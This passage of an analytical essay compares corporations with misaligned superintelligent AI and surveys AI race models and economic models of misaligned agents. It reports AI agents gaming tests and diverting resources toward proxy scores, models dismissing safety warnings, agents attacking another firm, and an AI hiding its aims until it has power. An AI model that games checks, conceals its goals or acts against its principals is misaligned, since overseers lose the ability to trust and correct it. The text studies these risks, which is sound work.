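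Farrell and Shalizi are hard to cite in support of the claim that corporations are superintelligences, though, because Farrell denies that markets, bureaucracies or language models are intelligent or can make choices. Three-Toed Sloth's *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on Shalizi's blog, likens language models to library catalogues. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay by the two for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Their advice to stop worrying about a machine uprising depends much more on this denial than on the comparison with markets. The denial was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it fits less well with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

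### Three conclusions from one comparison

People who accept the comparison between corporations and superintelligent AI draw opposite conclusions from it. Kuipers and Stross want to restrain corporations. Kuipers thought the risk of intelligent robots taking over was "very small" and worried instead that corporations would keep humans much as farmers keep dairy cows. He did not think this was inevitable. He argued that American law lets a board consider employees, neighbours and the environment if it can justify doing so by shareholders' long-term interests, so a company that puts profit above everything does so by choice.

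Others find the comparison reassuring. Corporations have helped make people far richer over the past two centuries without killing everyone, so if they are misaligned superintelligences, perhaps we could tolerate another kind too. A third group hopes to borrow from company law. Roberto Tallarita, a legal scholar quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), wrote that the problem of aligning AI is "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance", making managers serve the people they work for.

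These conclusions require different degrees of similarity between corporations and AI. The case for restraining corporations requires none, because tobacco companies would deserve regulation even if computers had never existed, so it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Borrowing from company law requires only that the two problems have a similar structure. The reassuring conclusion requires the most similarity, because a good safety record for corporations would be evidence about AI only if whatever made corporations safe is also present in AI.

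### What a company can and cannot do

The most thorough comparison is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital. Yudkowsky wrote much of that online encyclopedia's material on AI. It argues that corporations are far better than individuals at work they can divide. No single Boeing engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than hire a very strong player. Garry Kasparov also won a chess game against the rest of the world, whose players coordinated their moves online.

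AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk, uses Bostrom's distinction between collective, speed and quality superintelligence to argue that corporations come close only to the collective kind. They can sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity, and no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. Hiring more staff can help a company do more in a year, but the company still can't react faster than the people who make its decisions.

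This slowness gives governments time to respond, and Stross's examples show that they need a lot of time. The European Union's rule on cookie notices arrived in 2011, but he thinks it would have been useful in the mid-1990s. Uber had been operating for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross concludes that the law copes badly with corporations and would cope even worse with "true AIs". He mocks self-improving AI as a religious idea, but his argument about speed supports the people who worry about it.

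A company also has little power to improve its own intelligence, because most of that intelligence is in human brains that it can't redesign. Arbital points out that very few companies have even set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results embarrass managers. A company that wants a hundred more engineers as good as its best one has to find and train them, whereas software could be copied onto more computers. Arbital adds that copies of an AI could cooperate perfectly, and that an AI could improve its own algorithms until it surpassed all its rivals.

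That part of the comparison is uneven because it compares real companies, with their office politics, to a machine defined as powerful and single-minded. Developers already copy models routinely, but perfect cooperation between the copies and rapid self-improvement without human help are still predictions. The list is more useful as a guide to which developments in AI would make the record of corporations irrelevant.

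### How good is a thousand people's best idea?

A simple model shows why hiring more people does so little for the quality of a company's ideas. Suppose that each person who is asked for a strategy comes up with one whose quality follows a bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two-thirds of the ideas then score between 80 and 120. The company asks *n* people and uses the best idea. Its expected score is 100 + 20 × E(*n*), where E(*n*) is the expected largest of *n* draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mathematician John D. Cook computes it numerically from an integral:

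E(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ is the probability that a draw falls below *x*. The first *n* is there because any of the *n* people might have the best idea, and the power is *n* − 1 because the other *n* − 1 ideas must all be worse. For 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 people, E(*n*) is 0.56, 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. A video that applies the model to corporations gives lower scores, such as 107 for two people and about 125 for a hundred, but these would require a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12 rather than the 20 it states.

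The model overestimates the company because it assumes that people's ideas are independent and that somebody can reliably tell which is best. In practice, colleagues have often had the same training and read the same briefing, and managers make mistakes. The third column below assumes either that half of the variance in quality is common to everyone's ideas or that the manager's estimate of each idea has a random error with a standard deviation of 20. With these numbers, either flaw alone cuts the multiplier from 20 to about 14.1. The last column assumes both, which cuts it to about 8.2.

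| People asked | Independent ideas, perfect judge | One flaw | Both flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 105 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 113 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 126 |

With both flaws, a company of a thousand does worse than ten people with independent ideas and a perfect judge. Even without the flaws, asking all eight billion people on Earth would raise the expected best score to only about 228. An AI whose ordinary ideas scored 250 would usually beat humanity's best, although the model doesn't show whether anyone could build such an AI.

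Real judges also make systematic errors, because they may reject ideas that are too advanced for them to recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator thought was a mistake, but it turned out to be central to winning the game. A committee of strong human players would probably have rejected the move.

The model also understates what companies can do. Besides choosing among ideas, employees correct each other's drafts and build on work that others did decades earlier. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace argues that human power comes mostly from this kind of sharing and much less from individual intelligence. She notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with help from the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. If she is right, an AI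 cleverer than every employee could still be much weaker than the company, unless it was enormously cleverer or there were a great many copies of it.

### People who can refuse, leak or go to prison

The people inside a corporation never fully share its goals. An executive may pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison, or go home early. Arbital gives the example of a company that has a rival's chief executive assassinated. The company might gain, but the people who arranged the murder would take most of the legal risk and get only part of the benefit. Even a tobacco company is made up of people who would object to a plan that killed them. Employees can also refuse an order, resign or talk to journalists, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic. A government can try to change a company's behaviour by threatening its directors personally, without having to change the company's purpose.

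These brakes work best when the harm would fall on the staff. They work much less well when it falls on strangers or arrives decades later, which is why tobacco companies could sell cigarettes for so long despite having human employees. Stross says that cars kill about 1.25 million people a year, and he credits government regulation, not carmakers' consciences, for the safety of modern cars. So the complaint about corporations still stands, because they can do enormous damage while everyone in them behaves like a normal person. The staff would certainly object to a plan to exterminate humanity, but that would not stop the company from doing it by mistake with an AI they all believed was safe.

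### Does the case for AI risk prove too much?

Grace's article also contains the most careful version of the reassuring argument. She replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the usual case for AI risk. Corporations are likely to pursue goals, because that is useful. Their goals are likely to be bad for people, because nobody knows how to write down everything people value. A company told only to maximise revenue, for example, may do well for a while and then harm society. Corporations are also more capable than individuals, so they should gradually gather power until humans lose control of the future. Each step sounds about as plausible as it does for AI. Yet most people don't expect corporations to end the world, so the argument about AI must be missing something too.

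Grace anticipates the replies that corporations consist of humans, or aren't clever or coherent enough. She answers that if these are the reasons we have survived corporations, the case for AI risk has to mention them and show that they don't apply to AI. This seems right, and it means her objection corrects the case more than it refutes it. The missing premises are that AI differs from corporations in speed, copying, quality and human restraint, and some of these differences are easier to establish than others. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but far from certain.

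Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein supply one of the missing premises in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), where they argue that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity as a whole. A company employs a small part of the population, and its employees agree only partly on what they want, so they become harder to coordinate as it grows. AI systems might not have these limits. Jenner and Treutlein concede a lot to the continuation view by accepting that economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but they expect this to happen much more slowly than AI improves.

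Corporations are also an odd test, because we should compare the most powerful AI systems with the most powerful organisations, and the governments of the United States and China are much stronger than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have ruined the lives of millions of their own citizens. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted for ever. This record is much less reassuring than that of corporations, though it doesn't show that powerful organisations lead to human extinction either.

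Governments are also part of the reason corporations have been tolerable. They don't let companies own nuclear weapons, and they break up or take over companies that threaten to become rivals. The East India Company, which had a large army of its own, conquered much of India. We have survived corporations partly because governments stronger than them policed them, so our survival offers little reassurance about an AI system that was stronger than governments.

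### What contracts leave out

The analogy is most useful for understanding how instructions fail. Economists call a contract *complete* if it specifies what each side should do in every possible situation, which real contracts almost never do. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that the reward function used to train an AI is like an incomplete contract. It defines success for the system but leaves out much of what the designers, users and other people care about.

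Suppose a removal firm has a contract to clear a flat by noon, with a bonus for every hour it saves. The contract doesn't say what to do if a cat is asleep in one of the boxes. If twenty such circumstances could each be present or absent, there would be 2²⁰ (over a million) combinations, and no lawyer will write a clause for each. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the same difficulty for language models. A complete contract would need to specify the right action and reward for every possible pair of input and output, and there are far too many pairs to list.

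A human removal worker who finds a cat in a box takes it out without being told, guided by custom, conscience and a good guess about what a court would say. A machine rewarded only for speed would load the box with the cat inside, and a larger reward would make it load the box faster. Managers face the same problem when they pay teachers by test scores or salespeople by commission. The more strongly they reward the part of a job they can measure, the more effort people shift away from the part they can't.

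In this sense, a profit-seeking company does resemble a misaligned AI. Both pursue a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and both can do well on it by doing badly on everything it omits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that fills gaps in its instructions as people do, by connecting them to the norms and institutions around it. Language models have made part of this easier than it looked in 2018, since GPT-4o immediately supplied the missing clause in Thorstad's cancer example. But a model that can state a norm may still break it if doing so earns a higher reward.

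Some tools of corporate governance, such as audits, disclosure duties and spending limits, could apply to an AI agent much as they do to a manager. But an AI could not be imprisoned, and fines or threats of dismissal, which work on people who want money or a career, would affect it only if its training had given it some reason to care.

### A company without people

In 2012 Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no humans, not even shareholders. Stross said that companies keep employees only while they do their jobs more efficiently than software. If AI agents come to do most of a company's work, the corporation and the AI become a single thing, with the legal powers of a company and the speed of a machine. Even if such companies obeyed their owners, people might gradually lose influence over the economy. It would be worse if the companies didn't obey, because most of the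 restraints that made corporations tolerable depended on humans.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested how language models handle warnings inside a company by having them judge documents in a simplified corporate scenario. A single sentence naming profitability as the primary objective made the models more likely to dismiss borderline safety signals, even though it didn't tell them to discount risk. Milder wording, such as a request for "sound business judgment", had a similar effect. Each trial involved only one document, and the effect was confined to borderline cases, so this is not evidence that models would ignore obvious danger. One could object that the models were only following instructions. The paper answers that companies will give AI systems such instructions without wanting them to suppress warnings, which makes the instructions a good example of an incomplete contract.

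Human staff get such instructions too, but they differ from one another. Suppose ten employees see a warning and each has an independent 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If ten copies of one model see it and all reach the same judgement, the chance that none reports it is 70%, the same as for a single copy. Combining agents may also create problems that no single agent has. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a preprint by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues, *AI organizations are more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. If that finding holds in general, a regulator who tested each agent separately would underestimate the risk from the company.

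*How to Count AIs* (2026) disputes that "A-corps", companies made up of AI agents, would make things worse. One worry is that an AI could behave well for years while its company accumulated money, then turn on people once it had enough. The paper replies that a misaligned agent would want resources anyway and would otherwise acquire them in less visible ways. If it had to hold them through a company, the law could confiscate the assets and dissolve the company. The AIs in charge would also have a reason to develop ways of controlling their subordinate agents, which might be misaligned too.

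This argument is sensible for agents that are weaker than the state and keep their property where a court can find it. Kuipers noted that human owners already get around the second condition by setting up dummy corporations to hide who is responsible. An AI could do the same, and dissolving the company would not delete copies of the model running elsewhere. A court also often learns from an employee that something is wrong in a human company, but with an A-corp it would depend on audits, computer logs and perhaps other AI systems.

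## How competition lowers safety, in theory

Even a company with honest auditors and outspoken staff may release a system it thinks unsafe if it expects a rival to release one first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of this problem that is simple enough to solve by hand, and economists were still building on it in 2026.

### The leader and the runner-up

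In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

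A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by going below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

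*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the runner-up can beat a leader that starts at total safety by cutting its own safety to just below 0.7. The leader responds by dropping a few precautions, the runner-up drops a few more, and this continues until the runner-up has none left. By then the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, they stop when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.6, because the runner-up would get 0.3 by undercutting the leader and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting it win. The chance of disaster is then 40%.

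| Lead | Disaster risk, enmity 1 | Disaster risk, enmity 0.5 | Disaster risk, enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The most capable team wins in every cell of this table, as it would have if nobody had cut corners. Cutting corners therefore makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a game of this kind responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. This is some evidence that the model's logic also applies to teams that aren't perfectly rational, though a laboratory game can't show how much safety a real developer would give up.

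### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because it shrinks the expected lead. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The expected lead of the best of *n* teams over the second best is then μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of μ for two teams and a sixth for five. Raising μ always lowers the risk, because it makes skill matter more relative to recklessness.

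More surprisingly, knowledge is dangerous too. The next table applies their formulas to an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everybody's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and a reason to hurry if it is leading and sees a rival close behind. A team that knows nothing can respond only to the average situation, where cutting a few precautions gains it little. However, if enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own strength. With two teams and both values at 0.2, the risk is 67% if everyone knows everything and 89% if each team knows only its own strength. Extra teams can also slightly lower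 the risk if teams know only their own strength and μ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

Secrecy between AI developers can also add to the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace, because firms that are trying to hold each other back need to see whether the other has sped up. This is compatible with Armstrong's result, since his teams can't make a bargain and information only helps them compete. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

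### Who the rivals are

The equations have no term for money and would be the same if the teams were companies, air forces or religious orders. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust "between nations and groups". *To regulate or not* (2019) has a similar race, in which unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions. It explicitly includes competitors from the private and public sectors.

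In Armstrong's model, profit can matter only through its effect on enmity. A firm that cared only about its own profits, and expected to lose them all if a rival won, would have an enmity of 1. But the people in a firm would still be alive if the rival's AI worked, and might even own some of the rival's shares. A purely commercial rivalry should therefore have an enmity well below 1. A government that expected a rival with superintelligence to conquer it could easily have an enmity of 1. It might also prefer a disaster to the rival's victory, a case the model leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought falling behind was unacceptable.

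Some company leaders may think more like those officials than like ordinary businesspeople. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that we should assume they believe winning the race is "tantamount to deciding the fate of humanity". If so, their enmity comes mainly from fear of what a rival would do with the technology, and they would still have that fear if there were no profit in winning.

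But the model can't show that AI would be safe without a race, because it assumes that any team can be completely safe if it is willing to go slowly. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose *s* = 1 and never cause a disaster. People who hold the distinct-risk view reject that assumption, because they expect some danger to remain for even the most patient builder.

### Moloch

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), written four years before his reply to Chiang, makes a much more general argument about competition. Alexander uses the name of Moloch, a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for what he calls *multipolar traps*, in which people competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing something else that they all value. Once one competitor makes the sacrifice, Alexander argues, the others must make it too or lose out to someone who will. For example, cyclists who would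 all prefer a sport without doping may all end up doping, with much the same chances of winning as before.

Many commentators on Ginsberg's poem interpret Moloch as capitalism. *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory* quotes Alexander's answer that capitalism is "a piece of it, even a big piece", but "doesn't quite fit". Amateur cyclists can get caught in the competitive trap even when there is no prize money. An authoritarian government could perhaps stop its own citizens from competing, but Alexander thought it would still have to compete with foreign societies without that restraint.

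If he is right, the claim that capitalism causes the danger is partly true, because markets are especially efficient at making people compete. But a country that abolished its markets would still be in the trap as long as it had rivals abroad. The argument also implies that competition harms whatever it doesn't reward, so the effect of competition on safety depends on whether anyone pays for safety.

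Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. That change makes very little difference in Armstrong's race. If we treat it as a fall in enmity from 1 to 0.95, a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.30 to about 0.32, and the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 68%. A little goodwill can achieve more among people who deal with each other repeatedly, because they can return favours and punish cheats, but competitors racing to build the first superintelligence may not have the chance to do so.

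### Racing when everyone expects to lose

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a commercial race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

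They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

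An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Five firms are equally likely to win the race to build an AI, and building it carries a 20% chance of disaster. Success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, while every firm loses 100 in a disaster. Even a firm that was sure to win would expect a loss, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. But if four firms are racing anyway, the fifth can expect −20 if it stays out and −18.4 if it joins, because joining gives it a one-in-five chance of the prize. It should join unless its entry would raise the risk of disaster above about 21.6%. All five firms can reason this way, although each would be better off if nobody built the AI.

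A firm with no rivals would compare −12 with 0 and stop. The profit motive would protect the public here, because the owner doesn't want to lose 100 either. But this only works if the owner bears enough of the loss. If the firm lost only 30 in a disaster, because most of the harm fell on other people, it would expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 and go ahead.

The clearest way to separate the effect of profit from that of rivalry is to keep the firms and their wish for profit the same and change only whether they compete. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. It finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early for society's good, even where firms maximising their joint profit would have had the right incentives. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Competing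 firms may instead hold back and let a rival discover the dangers first, in which case too few of them enter the market.

These models weaken the claim that profit is the main problem, but they don't rule it out as a cause. *The Suicide Region* (2025) concludes that the race will stop only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, which is an argument for liability, not against profit itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the incentive to race into impatience for the reward, the part of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest to be first. Only the contest requires a rival, so a lone company, or a lone government with an election coming, could still have the other two incentives.

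The obvious remedy in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is fewer firms, but they don't recommend depriving firms of resources. Extra resources can lower the risk of doom in a market with few firms, because developers can put more into safety as well as speed, but can raise it in a crowded market. UChicago Harris adds that a firm may gain by making a convincing commitment to caution, since its rivals should then slow down too, and that a cautious public project could have a similar effect on private developers. The model also shows why companies might reasonably ask for regulation while racing, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety.

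All of this assumes that safety and speed compete for the same money, which is not true of every kind of safety. For example, an assistant that deletes its customers' files is a bad product, so preventing this also improves its quality. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that safety investments are hard to tell apart from improvements in quality, and that fierce competition should encourage them for many types of accident. It argues that companies instead neglect research into catastrophic risks. Customers can learn from many small accidents and switch to another supplier, but they can't learn this way from a catastrophe that happens once. The models of racing therefore apply much better to the disasters feared by people who worry about superintelligence than to everyday faults.

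### A market in which nobody is racing

Firms can also make AI more dangerous without racing each other. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies ordinary firms that use AI agents in production. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, assumes that the agents are somewhat misaligned and asks whether the market restrains them.

Each firm gives its agent some computing capacity. The agent can use it for the firm's work, such as writing software, or divert part of it to an unauthorised task that earns an apparent achievement, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem that the test was meant to check. The owner knows what the agent is after but can't directly control how it uses the capacity. After the agent has chosen, the owner hires workers. The agent chooses the amount of diversion, *b*, that maximises

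*J* = *m*(*X*) × Π(*A* − *b*; *p*, *w*) + *f*(*b*).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *J* | what the agent maximises |
| *A* | the firm's computing capacity |
| *b* | the capacity the agent diverts, which leaves *A* − *b* for useful work |
| Π | the firm's profit from useful work, before any common loss |
| *p*, *w* | the price of the product and the wage |
| *f*(*b*) | the proxy score, equal to ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀) |
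| ψ | the weight the agent puts on the proxy score |
| *b*₀ | a scale: the larger it is, the more slowly the reward for extra diversion shrinks |
| *X* | total diversion by all the agents in the economy |
| *q*(*X*) | the probability of a loss that hits every firm, equal to 1 − exp(−ξ*X*) |
| ξ | how strongly diversion raises that probability |
| ρ | the share of output that survives the loss |
| *m*(*X*) | the share of profit that people can expect to keep, equal to 1 − *q* + ρ*q* |

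The agent stops diverting capacity when diverting one more unit would lower expected profit by as much as it would raise the proxy score. If ψ is small enough, the agent may divert nothing. An agent can therefore have a misaligned objective and still behave well, because it gains more from useful work than from diverting capacity.

Price changes limit how much capacity the agents divert from useful work. If all the agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use and want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI both make the remaining useful capacity more valuable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. With the values Pinter uses to illustrate the model, halving the useful capacity reduces output by only 13% but raises the value of an extra unit of capacity by 74%.

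**A shared risk weakens this restraint.** Diversion by one firm's agent can harm other firms, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The more the agents divert, the more likely a shared loss becomes. Such a loss destroys profits but doesn't change the proxy score. An agent that passed a test in March keeps the credit even if the firm loses its income in June. As the expected profit falls, the proxy score becomes more attractive by comparison, so the agents divert even more.

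The two effects can produce more than one equilibrium, a state in which the agents divert exactly as much as they expect one another to. Pinter's illustration has three. The table adds the risk and output at each one, calculated from the illustration's equations with rounded values for diversion.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of common loss | Expected share of profit kept | Output before the loss, relative to no diversion | Stable? |
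|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 99% | yes |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 92% | no |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 66% | yes |

At the unstable point, a small error in the agents' expectations grows until they reach one of the other two equilibria. The same agents, with the same objective, can therefore end up behaving fairly well or very badly, depending on what they expect of each other. If the weight on the proxy score rose by just over 18%, the good equilibrium would disappear. But these conditions are deliberately extreme, with a common loss that destroys 99% of output.

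In this model, the owner wants the agent to pursue profit, so the more the agent cares about profit, the better it behaves. The market fails because each firm ignores its own small contribution to a shared risk, much as factory owners ignore their contribution to smog. This is a familiar harm of capitalism. But the agent is misaligned from the start, and the market would have nothing to make worse if owners could prevent diversion altogether.

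### Too much investment, or too little

When a firm decides how much AI capacity to install, it considers what its own agent will do but treats wages and the common risk as fixed. If all firms expand, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable at the margin. The agents then divert more of the new capacity than any single firm expected, which also raises the common risk. In a stable low-diversion equilibrium, firms therefore invest too much, and a small cut by all of them would make people better off. In one illustration, each firm installs 1 unit when about 0.86 would be best.

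This conclusion can reverse in an economy with two sectors. Suppose one makes software and the other makes the devices that run it. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. AI agents in the software sector then have a stronger reason to do useful work. In Pinter's example, agents divert about 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. Adding a little capacity in the low-diversion sector reduces total diversion and raises welfare, so the market invests too little there. A small charge on capacity helps in the high-diversion sector but does harm in the other. This exception would disappear if buyers could easily replace one product with the other.

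Owners can pay for hidden tests and other checks that reduce what an agent gains by cheating. Some of the benefit goes to other firms, which gives each owner a reason to buy too few checks. But when every firm checks more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and partly undoes the improvement. Firms would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk, but could buy too much or too little when there is one. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare, because it reduces diversion and the common risk without sacrificing useful output. So a law that required more checking might do little good by itself, while one that moved money from expansion to checking would help.

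Putting one AI in charge of many firms doesn't reliably solve the problem either. It would consider the risk to all its client firms, which a small agent ignores, and this would discourage diversion. But it would also consider that diversion lowers the wages those firms pay, which would encourage it.

The agents in Pinter's model can waste capacity and do damage, but they can't seize more capacity or refuse to let their owners replace them. They also care about the firm's profit, and prices would not discipline an agent that didn't. The model therefore covers misbehaviour that a firm might tolerate for years, and we can learn little from it about loss of control.

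Most of the paper's numbers are Pinter's own illustrations, not measurements of how much agents misbehave. To find plausible values, he asked four language models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that there is only one equilibrium. Two of the 36 scenarios that the models also supplied imply a chance of loss of about 68% and 83%. All these figures rest on AI systems' opinions about how AI systems misbehave, and Pinter notes that the low diversion comes largely from what the models were asked to supply, not from his equations. He suggests estimating his own model with data on how much capacity agents divert and how they respond when firms change their rewards.

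## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

In the race models, a developer gives up a precaution as soon as keeping it would let a rival win. If profit and rivalry dominate how real AI companies behave, we would expect them to keep their safety promises only until doing so threatens their profits or their lead. If something else also matters a good deal, they should sometimes sacrifice money or their lead for safety. Between late 2025 and the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic showed some of both kinds of behavior.

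A company's broken promises are easier to interpret than caution that loses it money. A company may pause training because it worries about the public, or because the pause is good business, given its worries about lawsuits, customers and new laws. Even a company that sacrificed billions for safety might build something dangerous if nobody knew how to build it safely. Companies' conduct is evidence about why they take risks, but it can't show how large the risks are.

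### How OpenAI acquired shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019, it added a for-profit subsidiary to help it scale up its research and deployment, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder.

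OpenAI planned to separate its business completely from its nonprofit. In May 2025 it announced instead that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after 18 months of negotiations that involved the attorneys general of two states. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. The nonprofit owns 26% of it. Microsoft owns 27%, a stake that Fortune (2025) put at about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. OpenAI no longer caps what investors can earn.

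Investors had a lot of influence over OpenAI's restructuring. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) says that the Japanese investor SoftBank reportedly approved a $22.5 billion funding round on condition that OpenAI finished restructuring. But the promise OpenAI gave up was a limit on investors' gains, not a safety precaution, and the nonprofit kept the formal control it would have lost under the original plan. The Decoder provides better evidence that growth crowded out safety. It reports that leading researchers who had left OpenAI earlier, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, warned that the company was focusing too heavily on growth at the expense of safety.

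Needing money is also different from wanting profit. Scientists who wanted to build AGI purely out of curiosity would need just as many computers, and in 2025 private investors were willing to pay for them. A government could have paid instead, and it would have set its own conditions.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's retreat had much more to do with safety. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that defined levels of AI capability and the precautions each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level.

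Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now contains a safety roadmap, rules for regular risk reports and their external review, industry-wide recommendations, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. One executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

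Anthropic made the pledge when the dangerous capabilities were further away and dropped it when keeping it could have meant losing its place among the leading companies, which is very close to what the race models predict. However, the company justified the decision by pointing to its rivals, not its shareholders. A charity that built frontier models would have the same reason to drop the pledge if it thought its competitors were less careful. The episode is therefore better evidence that competition weakens safety than that the pursuit of profit does.

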